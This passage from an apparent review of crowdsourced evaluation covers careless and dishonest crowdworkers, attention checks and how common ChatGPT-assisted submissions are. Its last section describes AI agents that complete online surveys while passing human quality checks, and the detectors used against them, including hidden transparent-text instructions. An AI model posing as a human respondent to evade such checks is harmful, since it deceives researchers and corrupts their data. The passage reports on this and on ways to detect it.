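The format probably explains much of the difference from preference tests. A worker who ignores the audio in a preference test still gives a plausible answer every time, whereas one who types without listening gets almost every word wrong. Typing also takes time, so skipping the audio saves a smaller part of the work. Some of the 27% who did not finish may have been would-be cheats who gave up when they saw what the task involved, but Isaac suspected that most of the dropouts couldn't get the sound to play.

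Careful workers still had an average error rate of 0.20, compared with 0.13 for the laboratory group of 20 students, who listened in a quiet room on good headphones. Workers who described themselves as students did hardly better than the rest, at 0.19, so the gap doesn't seem to come from who the workers were. Isaac attributed it to background noise and distraction, although workers' own reports of noise did not significantly predict their scores. Excluding cheats could not have closed the gap because there were hardly any.

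The crowd was nonetheless better at telling systems apart. With one American voice, the workers' transcriptions showed a clear difference between two synthesis methods, while the laboratory test, with five students per method, did not. Wolters and colleagues attribute this mainly to the larger number of listeners.

### Eighteen thousand pages of ratings

Careless work is harder to detect in opinion scores than in transcriptions. Maniati, Vioni and colleagues (2022) provide the largest body of evidence on opinion scores in *SOMOS*, a dataset for training programs that predict listeners' scores. They paid 987 Mechanical Turk workers in the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada to rate the naturalness of about 20,000 clips. The clips came from 200 variants of text-to-speech systems, all imitating the same woman's voice, and from recordings of the woman.

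Each page had 22 clips: 20 synthetic ones, one human recording, and one trapping question, in which the synthetic voice told the worker which score to choose. Workers had to play every clip before submitting a page, so they could not skip clips, as Buchholz and Latorre's counters had recorded workers doing. Maniati and colleagues checked the almost 18,000 submitted pages for four suspicious patterns.

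| Share of pages on which the worker | United States | United Kingdom | Canada | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the wrong score on the trapping question | 12.1% | 2.8% | 0.2% | 7.8% |
| Scored the human recording 1 or 2 out of 5 | 10.8% | 10.4% | 2.4% | 9.7% |
| Gave all the other clips the same score | 2.5% | 6.3% | 0.0% | 3.4% |
| Scored the synthetic clips, on average, above the human one or within 0.1 of it | 45.5% | 32.0% | 5.7% | 36.4% |
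| Did none of these | 49.0% | 66.2% | 93.5% | 59.8% |

About 40% of all pages showed at least one of the patterns, but some patterns are much stronger evidence than others. Failing the trapping question is the most direct sign that a worker wasn't listening. A worker who guesses will pick the right score one time in five, so the 7.8% failure rate suggests that workers were guessing on about 10% of pages, and on about 15% in the United States.

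Scoring synthetic speech as highly as the human recording is much weaker evidence of cheating, as is a low score for the hidden reference in a MUSHRA test of modern voices. This pattern alone made at least 19% of all pages suspicious. However, an American linguist who completed about 100 pages never triggered any of the four checks. That suggests a trained listener could hear the difference between the synthetic and human speech, but one linguist's results can't show whether ordinary listeners would hear it.

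Half of the American pages were suspicious, compared with 6.5% of the Canadian ones, although everyone did the same task with the same checks. But only 51 Canadians took part. Each clip needed at least two Canadian ratings, so they must have completed about 40 pages each on average, and a few conscientious people could account for much of the low Canadian rate. The American test attracted 785 workers and finished in four hours, while the Canadian one took two weeks. Perhaps a large and busy market draws more people who rush through tasks, but it's impossible to separate that effect from other differences between the groups using these numbers.

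The suspicious pages did surprisingly little harm to the ranking of the systems. With every page included, the correlation between the workers' ranking of the 200 systems and the linguist's was 0.90, where 1 would mean an identical order. This was higher than the correlation for any single country. Each system had about 1,800 ratings, enough for a lot of random error to cancel out. But the workers' scores were higher than the linguist's on average, so agreement about the order doesn't mean the scores were right.

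Bad pages seem to matter more for the scores of single clips, which had only about 20 ratings each. Maniati and colleagues trained the same prediction program twice, once on all the ratings and once on only those from unsuspicious pages. Its correlation with listeners' scores for single clips was 0.30 with the full data and 0.45 with the cleaned data. They tested each version against ratings of its own kind, so the improvement may partly reflect an easier test. Still, the cleaned scores were more predictable even though they were based on fewer ratings per clip.

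### Exclusion rates in recent tests

In recent papers, the share of workers or answers that failed the researchers' checks ranges from 0 to 80%. *Audio-Based Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality* (Haq, Castilho and Graham, 2025) reports the highest figure. In that study, 242 Mechanical Turk workers listened to machine translations in a synthetic voice and rated how well each matched a written reference. About a fifth of the items were checks, either repeats of earlier translations or copies with some words randomly replaced. To pass, workers had to score the damaged copies lower than the originals, by clearly more than their scores varied on the repeats. Only 48 workers passed. A similar share, 42 of 225, passed in a version of the task without audio, so listening was not the main obstacle.

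An attentive worker with erratic scores could fail this test, because each batch of 100 items has only about 20 checks. When deciding whose work to approve, Haq and colleagues also examined the score differences and looked for very short completion times, sliders that never moved and identical ratings throughout. They approved only 52 of the 242 workers, so they evidently thought most of the failures reflected bad work.

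At the other extreme, no listener in the paired comparison tests of *SpeechSplice* (2026) met the criteria for exclusion. Native listeners from Prolific and the Japanese platform Lancers heard two clips and said which one contained the name or word on the screen. The answer buttons did not work until both clips had finished. In three trials per listener, neither clip contained the word, and the listener had to say so. Four groups of 20 listeners together made one mistake in 240 of these trials. The researchers excluded ten English submissions, but only because their own configuration error had given those workers the wrong set of clips.

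Besides the choice of platforms, the task probably helped. Careful listeners have little room to disagree about whether they heard a particular name, but more when they judge how natural a voice sounds. The paper's separate MOS test had no such trials, so the attentiveness of its listeners is unknown.

In *Comparative Evaluation of Text and Audio Simplification*, Barai, Leroy and Ahmed (2025) paid Mechanical Turk workers $7.50 to listen to synthetic readings of four medical texts, each lasting more than a minute, and answer questions about them. They removed 16 of the 60 people who finished, either for entering the wrong completion code or for spending under a minute on more than one recording and its multiple-choice questions. One minute was the fastest that the author could get through a recording and its questions by fast-forwarding while still giving thoughtful answers. They also dropped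 19 responses from the remaining workers for failed attention checks.

Of the 44 people Barai and colleagues kept after their checks, 34 said they had a master's degree, compared with 11 of 45 in the study they were replicating. That share is implausibly high for a general sample of American workers. Some may have misreported their education or clicked through the question, in which case the checks let careless people through.

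The share of ratings rejected can depend as much on how strict the checks are as on the workers. *DMOSpeech* (2024) notes that workers may "game" a test by answering at random or skipping the reference recording. It reports that 40% of the ratings in the smaller of its two Prolific studies were invalid because stricter validation led to more failures. *SpeechOp* (2025) used similar rules, discarding a worker's ratings if they scored two different speakers above 3 out of 5 for similarity or gave a pair of identical clips less than 4 on anything. Each worker faced four checks. If careful listeners had a 10% chance of failing each one, and a single failure meant exclusion, about 34% of them would lose their ratings.

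In *Analyzing Repetition and Interference Effects in Memory-Constrained User Simulators* (2026), Prolific workers heard four passages of synthetic speech, once each and with no way to pause, and answered an attention question after each one. The researchers excluded the 40 people who got at least one question wrong. Of those, 32 had missed one question and 8 had missed two, so a rule that allowed one mistake would have excluded only 8.

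The exclusion rate also depends on whether screening failures are counted. In *ASR Ensembling for Phoneme Intelligibility Evaluation of Speech Anonymizers*, Ménestrel, Möller and colleagues (2026) tested how well people could make out words from voice-disguising software and one text-to-speech system. Of 188 people who started on Prolific, 61 failed a screening stage that included a headphone check. Of the 102 who went on to rate clips, three failed the trapping questions. The exclusion rate is 3% of the raters, or 34% of everyone who started if screening failures are included.

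| Test | What the researchers removed or flagged | Share |
|---|---|---|
| *SpeechSplice* | No listener for failing checks, in four groups of 20 | 0% |
| Isaac, first experiment | 2 of 161 eligible workers who finished | 1% |
| Ménestrel and colleagues | 3 of 102 raters, after screening | 3% |
| Buchholz and Latorre | Answers, using both measures | 18.5% |
| Barai and colleagues | 16 of 60 workers | 27% |
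| *DMOSpeech*, smaller study | Ratings | 40% |
| Maniati and colleagues | Pages with a suspicious pattern | 40% |
| Haq and colleagues, audio version | 194 of 242 workers | 80% |

An average of these figures would mean very little because some count people and others count answers, which gives more weight to workers who do many tasks. The low rates mostly come from tasks with a right answer, and the high rates from ratings or from checks that an honest person could fail.

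Many papers can't go in the table because they describe their checks without saying how many people failed. Lechler, Moradi and Balic (2025), in *Crowdsourcing MUSHRA Tests in the Age of Generative Speech Technologies*, give exact rules for disqualifying listeners but not the number disqualified. Girard, D'Avirro and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Likeness and Conversational Preference Diverge for Synthesized Agent Speech in Customer-Service Calls*, gave each listener four attention checks, in which one of the voices told the listener to choose it. They report that 455 listeners remained in one study and 199 in the other, but not how many started. *Ready to Speak* (2026) describes recruiting a second batch of people to reach 14 who passed its checks. It doesn't say how many failed, which matters considerably when the final group is that small.

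## Cheating and careless work in dialogue and text evaluation

Careless work is harder to spot in dialogue and text evaluation than in a listening test, because the requester often has no audio player to monitor and even a careful reader may be unsure whether a conversation went well. When researchers began paying Mechanical Turk workers to judge dialogue systems around 2010, they had to devise their own rules for which ratings to accept.

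### Early tests of telephone systems

In *Collection of User Judgments on Spoken Dialog System with Crowdsourcing*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2010) had workers read transcripts of calls to Let's Go, an automated telephone line that gave bus times in Pittsburgh. Workers earned 5 cents per call for answering five questions, such as whether the system had given the caller the information they wanted. About 700 workers rated 11,000 calls in 45 days.

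The researchers rejected ratings that took less than 15 seconds, and all the work of anyone who gave identical answers for many calls. They also checked the remaining answers for consistency. Two of the five questions covered success in different ways, so a worker's answers to them had to agree with each other. They also had to agree with a label that software gave the call by searching its transcript for certain phrases. When the answers didn't agree, the team read the call, rejected answers that looked random, and approved the rest if the call was ambiguous.

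The team approved 76% of the ratings, but its consistency rules would have accepted many random ones. For a call that the software had labelled complete, four of the seven answers to one question and three of the five answers to the other were acceptable. A worker answering at random would pass 4/7 × 3/5 = 34% of the time on these calls, and about 26% of the time across all calls. A worker who rated every call a success would pass on the 55% of calls labelled complete.

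Some workers apologised after a rejection and others complained. Workers interpreted "success" differently. If the system had no information to give, some blamed the database and counted the call as a success, while others counted it as a failure. Yang and colleagues accepted both answers.

The researchers took the match between the approved ratings and the software's labels as a sign that the ratings were reliable. This is weak evidence, because a match was one of the usual conditions for approval. A smaller experiment, in which 48 workers each rated 30 calls and the researchers kept all the ratings, is more convincing. Chance-corrected agreement was above 0.6 on the outcome of the call, but below 0.3 on whether the system was good overall. Most of these workers must have read the calls to agree about the outcome, so their disagreement about quality was probably honest.

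Workers who evaluate a dialogue system by phone can't skim the conversation as they could a transcript. In *Real user evaluation of spoken dialogue systems using Amazon Mechanical Turk*, Jurčíček, Keizer and colleagues (2011) had workers call three versions of a system that recommended restaurants in Cambridge. At the end of the call, the system gave workers a code to unlock the feedback form only if some real interaction had taken place. The researchers compared 140 workers, who earned $0.20 a call, with 17 people recruited in Cambridge, who earned $0.80.

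| Share of calls, all three systems together | Mechanical Turk workers | Cambridge users |
|---|---|---|
| Caller said they had found everything | 64% | 63% |
| System met the caller's actual requests | 49% | 46% |
| System met the requests in the assigned scenario | 33% | 45% |

Both groups claimed success much more often than the call logs justified. The researchers also checked 30 calls by hand and found that all the calls users had rated as failures had failed, but many of the calls they had rated as successes had failed too. They concluded that people report a failure only when something has gone seriously wrong. Cheating is an unlikely explanation, since the better-paid Cambridge users overstated success just as much.

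The workers were much worse at following instructions. A scenario might tell them to find a cheap Chinese restaurant in the city centre and ask for its postcode, and callers would forget one of the details. Two of the three systems swapped places between the two groups when they were scored against the assigned scenarios, but all three ranked in the same order in both groups when they were scored against what callers had actually asked for. By scoring the second way, the requester could remove most of the effect of this carelessness without excluding anyone.

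### A deliberately bad chatbot

A code shows that a worker spoke to the system, but not that they rated it carefully. In *Achieving Reliable Human Assessment of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems*, Ji, Graham and colleagues (2022) checked the ratings by giving each worker one deliberately terrible chatbot.

Each worker held six typed conversations in random order, five with real systems and one with the degraded system. They had to send at least ten messages in each. After every conversation, they used sliders from 0 to 100 to rate how much they agreed with seven statements, such as that the chatbot was fun or kept repeating itself.

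The degraded system ignored what the worker typed. It picked a random reply from a collection of other conversations and replaced some of the words with words from elsewhere. When one user asked how it was doing, it answered, "I do not have a job. I have broken have a job."

The researchers then tested whether each worker had rated the degraded system significantly lower than the real ones (p < 0.05), and dropped the data from workers who had not.

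Comparing a worker's scores for the real systems and the degraded one catches cheating that gold questions can miss. If a requester slips in an excellent conversation and requires a score of at least 80, a worker who gives everything 95 will pass. Ji and colleagues say that, in their experience, many workers try giving everything a high score. That worker fails the comparison because the real and degraded systems get the same score. So does a worker who gives everything 20, who would pass a gold question that requires a low score. The hidden reference in a MUSHRA test has the same weakness as the excellent conversation, since anyone who gives every clip 100 will rate it above 90.

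The check also suits live conversations, where no two workers see the same conversation and there is no answer key. It compares each worker's ratings only with that worker's other ratings, so nobody fails for being harsher or more generous than other workers.

Ji and colleagues ran the evaluation three times. The second run repeated the first exactly, and in the third they told workers what to talk about.

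| | First run | Second run | Third run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers | 249 | 248 | 248 |
| Share who passed | 69.5% | 56.0% | 69.0% |
| Minutes per conversation, workers who passed | 6.53 | 6.87 | 6.60 |
| Minutes per conversation, workers who failed | 7.04 | 7.58 | 6.70 |

The workers who failed took slightly longer than those who passed, so a minimum completion time would not have caught them. They may have been multitasking or struggling with the English. The low pay probably also discouraged careful work. Six conversations took about 40 minutes and earned $0.99, or roughly $1.50 an hour.

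The pass rates in the first two runs differ by more than chance is likely to explain, even though the task was identical. After filtering, however, the two runs gave ten systems very similar average scores, with a correlation of 0.969. For 82% of system pairs, the runs also agreed on whether one system was significantly better and, if so, which one.

Part of that high correlation comes from the choice of systems. Four of the ten were clearly worse than the other six, and any reasonable group of workers would have noticed. Among the best six, the correlation between the runs is 0.82. Agreement was also lower, at 0.646, on whether it was obvious that the user was talking to a chatbot.

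### Limits of the degraded-system check

Honest workers can fail this test by bad luck. Most workers gave the degraded system only seven ratings, all about the same conversation, and the real systems also scored low, averaging about 39 out of 100 in the first run even after filtering. A careful worker who gave the degraded system 20 would show a gap of around 20 points. If individual ratings vary with a standard deviation of 25, a gap of that size reaches significance only about half the time. Someone who clicks at random should pass no more than 5% of the time. The 30% to 44% of workers who failed probably include a fair number of careful people.

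Chatbots have improved enormously since 2022, which creates the opposite problem. Suppose current systems deserve a score of 80 and the degraded one deserves 10. A worker who clicks at random on half the questions will give them about 65 and 30 on average. This 35-point gap is much bigger than the careful worker's in 2022, so a half-attentive worker will now often pass. Passing is also weak evidence that a worker can tell two good chatbots apart. A requester could use a less obviously broken system, such as a small, older model, but then more of the honest workers would fail.

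It is also unclear how much the filtering improved the results, though Ji and colleagues do compare the workers who passed with those who failed. When two workers who had passed rated the same set of systems, the correlation between their ratings was most often between 0.6 and 0.7. For pairs who had failed, it could take almost any value. The workers who failed also wrote less, with a median of 48 words per conversation instead of 63. These differences suggest that the filter removed many people who made less effort.

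However, the paper doesn't give the ranking based on everyone's ratings. That ranking might have been nearly as good as the filtered one, as it was when Maniati and colleagues kept all the suspicious pages in their ranking of speech systems. To show that the filter was worth losing about a third of the data, the researchers would have needed to compare the two runs again without filtering.

### Cheating or a task that is too hard

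Some workers fail because they can't do what the requester wants. Aicher and colleagues describe three studies in which this seems to have been at least as big a problem as dishonesty.

The first is their test of the system that argued about marriage, in which they excluded 90 of 292 people for spending less than 30 seconds on the introduction. The introduction and video were easy to skip, and only 35% of users spent long enough there to read the text and watch the video, so many who had missed part of the introduction stayed in the data.

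Skipping it did little harm in the menu version, where the screen listed every available choice. People using the speech version had to know what they could ask for and put it in their own words. Some kept repeating the same request without reacting to the system's reply, yet only 15% used the help options. One complained, "I was stuck in the argument and could not get back". So many people gave up that the speech version needed seven times as many participants to reach its target.

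Skipping the introduction was careless, but the behavior that followed looks more like confusion, since most of the speech users who remained in the data continued past the required ten arguments.

In the second study, 70 people read debates that software had put together from arguments on the web. For each contribution they answered three yes-or-no questions: whether they understood it, whether it addressed the point it was replying to, and whether it contradicted the speaker's own position. Afterwards, 29 participants said that at least one of these categories was incomprehensible. The people who had tested the study beforehand, some of them experts on argumentation, struggled too. They had no obvious reason to cheat, so their difficulties suggest that the task itself was hard.

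The participants disagreed so much that the researchers kept only the three people in each group of seven who agreed most with one another. This discarded 40 of the 70 people and can hide the fact that a question was ambiguous. If four people in a group read the question about contradiction one way and the other three read it another way, the three who agree most will probably share a reading, so the remaining answers will look consistent.

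The third study contains the clearest cheating. Participants watched videos of walks through a university building and wrote directions for a navigation system. The researchers report 97 participants, but their counts add up to 100:

| What the participant provided | Number |
|---|---|
| Usable directions | 74 |
| Correct but unfinished directions | 8 |
| Wrong directions, or ones that needed a lot of correction | 15 |
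| Nothing, but collected the payment | 3 |

The first three groups add up to 97, so the people who entered nothing were probably never counted as participants. Aicher and colleagues assume that these people got the code for claiming payment from other workers.

The researchers excluded the last two groups, which made up 18% of the data. Only the three false claims, or 3%, are certainly cheating. Some of the other 15 had written "left" instead of "right", which is an easy mistake. The eight unfinished descriptions may be partly due to a timer that was meant to make sure people watched the whole video. The researchers think these eight people saw no need to continue once it had run out.

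### Stories rated by workers and teachers

Giving the same task to skilled people who have little reason to rush can help separate carelessness from difficulty. Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer (2021) did this with three English teachers in *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation*. The teachers and the Mechanical Turk workers rated 200 short stories by people and 200 by GPT-2, an early language model whose stories often stopped making sense. They scored each story from 1 to 5 for grammar, coherence, relevance to a prompt, and how enjoyable it was.

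One group of workers rated only GPT-2's stories. Three other groups, on three different days, rated only the human-written stories. Another group saw a human-written story and a GPT-2 story side by side.

| | Coherence, human | Coherence, GPT-2 | Relevance, human | Relevance, GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers who saw one kind of story | 3.92 to 4.11 | 3.82 | 3.46 to 3.71 | 3.44 |
| Workers who saw both side by side | 3.83 | 3.39 | 3.49 | 2.70 |
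| Teachers | 4.38 | 3.73 | 3.82 | 2.54 |

When each worker saw only GPT-2 stories or only human-written ones, the two kinds got almost the same scores, but workers who saw both together clearly preferred the human stories. All these workers met the same entry requirements, so the first result can't be entirely due to carelessness. Workers who read only muddled stories may start giving a 4 to one that is slightly less muddled.

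This also makes the comparison with the teachers less fair than it looks. The teachers rated all 200 human stories before they started on GPT-2's, so they knew what a good one looked like. They said they needed 10 to 20 stories to get used to the scale, whereas most workers rated only one or two. *OpenMEVA* (2021) gave workers more to compare by having each one rate seven stories together, including one by a person and one that the researchers had deliberately damaged, for instance by shuffling it.

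Even when the workers rated human and GPT-2 stories side by side, the gap between their ratings of the two was 68% as large as the teachers' gap for coherence, 62% for relevance and 67% for enjoyment. Random answers in about a third of the ratings would shrink the gap like this, but so would avoiding the ends of the scale.

The timing data suggest that many of the workers were not reading the stories. Mechanical Turk's record of working time was unreliable because, as in Buchholz and Latorre's tests, workers kept several tasks open at once, so Karpinska and colleagues measured the time between submissions instead. One worker averaged 360 seconds per story by Mechanical Turk's record but had a median of 13 seconds between submissions.

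On average, 42% of the ratings came from workers whose median time was under 40 seconds, and this share ranged from 20% to 72% across experiments. Reading a story of about 135 words at 240 words a minute takes 34 seconds, which leaves 6 seconds for the four ratings. A fast, honest worker's median might therefore fall just below 40 seconds, but nobody can do the task properly in 13 seconds.

In one experiment with human-written stories, removing the fast workers raised the average coherence score from 3.92 to 4.33, close to the teachers' 4.38. Relevance and enjoyment scores barely changed. Even when the researchers tightened the entry requirements to at least 10,000 approved tasks and a 99% approval rate, 35% of the ratings came from workers who were too fast.

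Paying three workers to rate each of 200 stories cost $144, and paying three teachers cost $187.50. But if 42% of the workers' ratings are useless, getting the same number of usable ones costs about $248, which makes the teachers cheaper. Requesters who don't know any teachers may have to pay more. Three teachers hired through a freelance website cost $262.50, and they also preferred the human-written stories.

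The teachers did not find the task easy either. They spent an average of 87 seconds on each GPT-2 story, compared with 70 on each human-written one, partly because they were trying to work out what the author had meant, without knowing it was a machine. When two of them met to discuss 60 of their biggest disagreements, they first rated the stories again, and in about 20% of cases one of them contradicted their own earlier score.

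### Careless ratings of newer language models

Newer models make fewer obvious mistakes, so workers have to read more closely to find them. In *Real-World Summarization*, Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025) asked 124 Prolific workers to check one-line hotel highlights written by a language model. Each worker compared ten highlights with descriptions of the hotels and marked anything that was wrong, misleading or missing from the description. Two of the ten were attention checks with an obvious error, such as views across the Hudson River from a hotel in Dubai.

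Only 24% of the workers passed both checks. If the two checks were equally difficult and independent, workers passed each one about half the time. The researchers had run three pilot studies, admitted only native English speakers with approval rates above 90%, and offered a bonus of £4.60 an hour for passing, on top of base pay of £8.

Carelessness must explain some of the failures, because anyone who read the text would be unlikely to miss a mention of the Hudson River in Dubai. But workers also marked too many errors. The company's own experts checked 60 of the marked passages and found no error in 32 of them. Schmidtová and colleagues suspect that workers who couldn't quickly find a fact in a long description assumed that the model had made it up.

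An older set of ratings of similar highlights suggests that the task's difficulty was part of the problem. Those raters only had to say whether a highlight contained an error and what type it was, and roughly two thirds passed a single attention check. A little under half would have passed two checks of the same difficulty, still about twice the 24% who passed in the harder version. The comparison is rough because the workers and the checks were different.

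Schmidtová and colleagues conclude that crowdworkers are unsuitable for tasks that combine long texts with subjective judgements. One study with a 24% pass rate can't establish that for every such task, but it shows that a bonus and a few pilots may not be enough to ensure careful work.

Companies also pay people to choose between chatbots' answers, and use the choices to train new models. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) argues that people can choose badly because they are tired or lack expertise, and that unmonitored people will drift towards random answers to save effort. However, the paper assumes this for a mathematical model and does not measure how often it happens.

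*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes the checks behind one large collection of such choices. In the training phase, 9.4% of the tasks were attention tests, and anyone who failed two was removed. Auditors also checked participants' written reasons for their choices for poor explanations, copied text and signs of AI use. The organisers removed more than 350 people for failing several checks. They first tried to help people improve, so others may have started carelessly and stayed.

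In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), 165 American crowdworkers repeated text classification tasks from published research. They agreed with the original human coders consistently less than other human coders or language models did, even though the researchers had checked for bots and blocked copying and pasting. But the crowdworkers disagreed more about texts that other people or the language models had also found ambiguous. Random clicking would not produce that pattern, so at least some of them were reading the texts.

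## Workers who use AI to answer

A worker asked to choose between two summaries can paste both into a chatbot and submit its answer without reading them. This is an AI-assisted response, which is one that a person submits but a chatbot supplied or materially shaped. An AI agent, which is software that operates a web browser, can open the page, read the instructions, fill in the ratings and submit them without the account holder's involvement.

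Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2026), in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, place the two on a continuum of decreasing human involvement. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, distinguish an agent that completes a survey after a person gives it the link from one that works on a platform without any human help. The second kind would also need an account, a believable history and a way past the platform's identity checks, which is much harder.

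Using AI is not always cheating, since some tasks allow it and many have no rule about it. A worker may also give a more accurate rating after asking a chatbot to explain a difficult word. But the requester cannot tell from a rating alone whether the worker or an AI chose it.

### One submission in a hundred

Most estimates of AI use rely on what workers admit or on software that guesses whether AI wrote a text. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, instead matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers with the workers' records of 712,930 submissions to more than 127,000 studies. All 408 workers used ChatGPT at least weekly, and the submissions ran from December 2022 to February 2026.

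The researchers looked for messages that a worker had sent to ChatGPT between starting and finishing a task, and found them in 1.76% of submissions. A language model then read these exchanges and judged that ChatGPT had supplied at least part of an answer in 7,100 submissions, or 1.00% of the total. The lead author checked 100 of the submissions with messages by hand, and chance-corrected agreement with the model was 0.76, so some of the labels are wrong. But even if ChatGPT had helped with every submission that had messages, the rate of assistance in these histories would be only 1.76%.

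Although assistance was rare, 68.4% of the workers had used it at least once. They had many opportunities, averaging about 1,750 submissions each. Only 13.5% had used ChatGPT on 2% or more of their submissions. The 21 heaviest users, 5% of the group, produced 64% of the assisted submissions, or about 217 each. The other 387 workers averaged about seven. Without the 21 heaviest users, the overall rate of assisted submissions would have been 0.40%.

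Workers used ChatGPT for ratings, choices or exact answers in 52.6% of the assisted submissions and for free-form answers in 57.5%, and some submissions included both. In 55.1%, ChatGPT contributed to something subjective or personal, such as a preference or an evaluation. Most workers seem to have asked for help with particular questions rather than with the whole task. In 40% of assisted submissions, workers had a single exchange with ChatGPT, and in the rest, the time between the first and last messages was typically 29% of the working time.

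Requesters approved 99.6% of the AI-assisted submissions and 99.7% of the others. They also approved all 60 assisted submissions that had a payment decision and where the chat clearly showed that the study prohibited AI. These rates put the chance of detection and lost pay, *p* in the payoff condition for cheating, close to zero.

Sehgal and colleagues also surveyed 2,500 Prolific workers without selecting for AI use. Of the 504 they asked directly, 11.3% said they had used AI to help with a Prolific study. The others answered through a list experiment, in which people say how many statements on a list are true without saying which ones. Some lists include the sensitive statement and others don't, so the difference in the average count estimates the share of people it applies to. This method gave 14.2%, which was not significantly higher than the result from the direct question.

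Both figures are probably too low. About 63% of the surveyed workers used ChatGPT at least weekly. If 68.4% of those had used it on a study, as in the group that shared chat histories, then at least 43% of all surveyed workers would have done so. The people who shared their histories may have been more inclined to use AI, but workers may also forget asking ChatGPT a question during one of hundreds of tasks.

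The 1% estimate covers only one platform and one chatbot, and 76.5% of the workers used another AI service more than once a month. If they had consulted other services on three times as many submissions as ChatGPT, the true rate would be as high as 4%. People who cheat a lot may also be less willing to share their histories, although those who withheld their Prolific records used ChatGPT about as much as those who shared them. However, choosing weekly ChatGPT users probably raised the estimate. The researchers also counted assistance whether or not the study allowed it, and could not see whether workers submitted what ChatGPT suggested.

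### Why single tasks give higher estimates

Researchers who study one task at a time have often found much more AI use. In June 2023, *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023) estimated that 33% to 46% of Mechanical Turk workers had used a language model to summarise research abstracts. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) repeated the task with 168 Prolific workers and estimated 33% to 35%. Its classifier was trained on summaries that people wrote before chatbots were common and on summaries by OpenAI's models. The classifier labelled 55% of summaries as synthetic among workers who had copied text, and 9% among those who hadn't. It had no information about copying, so this difference is good evidence that it was detecting something real.

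More recent estimates for Prolific are lower. Asher, Gold and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences*, recorded keystrokes from 928 people in three studies with written answers. About 9% submitted text that they could not have typed on the page. They may have used AI or got the answer from someone else.

Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran the same five-minute survey about drones on two platforms in the summer of 2025. They flagged people who had copied questions and pasted in outside text, had pasted something for every written question, or admitted using AI. They flagged 8% of 50 people on Prolific and 83.7% of 49 on Mechanical Turk, even though both groups had approval ratings above 98%. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk group and nobody on Prolific had closely related internet addresses, which suggests that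 some of the Mechanical Turk accounts may have been coordinated.

The Prolific figure of 8% is based on only four people, so the true rate could plausibly be from 2% to 19%. A longer version of the survey caught one person in 50.

| Source | Platform and task | Estimated AI use |
|---|---|---|
| Veselovsky and colleagues | Mechanical Turk, summaries | 33–46% of workers |
| Veselovsky and colleagues | Prolific, summaries | 33–35% of workers |
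| Xu and Malkin | Mechanical Turk, survey with written answers | 83.7% of workers |
| Xu and Malkin | Prolific, same survey | 8% of workers |
| Asher and colleagues | Prolific, three studies with written answers | About 9% of workers, including other outsourcing |
| Sehgal and colleagues | Prolific, all kinds of study | 1.00% of submissions |

Workers can use AI often on some tasks even if the overall rate is only 1%. If one task in twenty asks for writing that a chatbot could easily supply, and workers use AI on 10% of those tasks and 0.5% of all others, the overall rate is just under 1%, and about half of the assisted submissions come from each kind of task. Lin (2026) likewise argues in *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* that the risk varies across research settings, and cites reported use approaching a third in text-rich tasks. The methods also differ,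 since keystroke records can catch people using any chatbot, while Sehgal and colleagues could detect only ChatGPT.

A requester should therefore use the estimate from the task most similar to their own. They should expect more AI use when workers have to write summaries or explain their choices than when a single click is enough. Sehgal and colleagues also found that assistance was more common in longer and better-paid tasks, so comparing two long reports may be riskier than rating one sentence.

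None of these estimates is specifically for listening tests. To have a chatbot judge a synthetic voice, a worker would have to get the sound into it, which takes more effort than pasting text. Clicking at random is faster. This suggests that AI assistance is less common in listening tests, but that is a guess based on incentives.

### How many respondents are agents

The dispute over AI agents began when Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, built an AI that could answer surveys coherently and pass the usual quality checks. He called it "an autonomous synthetic respondent", as 404 Media's *A Researcher Made an AI That Completely Breaks the Online Surveys* reported. Westwood warned of an existential threat to online survey research. Early in 2026, he and Samuel Frederick audited one platform, using data on typing speed and pasting, and argued that the contamination was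 "real and substantial". According to Sehgal and colleagues, Westwood and Frederick projected that a 4.4% rate of AI assistance would inflate a result by 2.3 percentage points.

Rothschild and colleagues replied that this work conflated people who get help from chatbots with agents that complete surveys, and that it never tested whether an agent could keep taking part on a platform without being caught. They also complained that Westwood had withheld his code, and that the audit came without its questionnaire, sampling plan or analysis, so nobody could tell whether the rate was an artefact of the method. They thought routine quality controls would have removed some of the flagged responses. *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, which had published Westwood's work, rejected the reply, and Rothschild and colleagues published it themselves. One of them works for Prolific and another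 used to advise it.

Because an AI agent has been shown to complete a survey, requesters can no longer treat passing an ordinary attention check as good evidence that a person answered. The demonstration doesn't show how often agents are used this way.

Two of the same critics then helped to count agents directly. In *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues (2026) recruited 5,200 respondents from 10 platforms. Their software flagged 11% to 16% of respondents on Mechanical Turk, but no more than 1% on any other platform. The flagged responses looked more like the work of old-fashioned scripts than of language models. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that when the researchers had three chatbots take the survey, they did better than people on nearly every measure, while the flagged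 respondents had done badly.

Prolific funded this study and made the detector. In a test, the detector caught all 125 surveys completed by agents and wrongly flagged none of the 124 completed by people. The test used only five agent products, so it doesn't show how well the detector catches others. Westwood objected that outsiders can't verify the results because Prolific won't share the tool, the same complaint the critics had made about his code.

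In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) tried twelve tests for detecting AI agents on 211 people who took the survey in person and on several kinds of agent. Five worked well. One analysed typing patterns, another was a standard bot detector, and two hid instructions in transparent text that software can read but people can't see. The fifth was a "reverse shibboleth", a question that is easy for AI but hard for people.

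| Respondents | Share failing at least one of the five tests |
|---|---|
| People in person | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 6.0% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 10.8% |
| Clickworker | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics panel | 19.6% |
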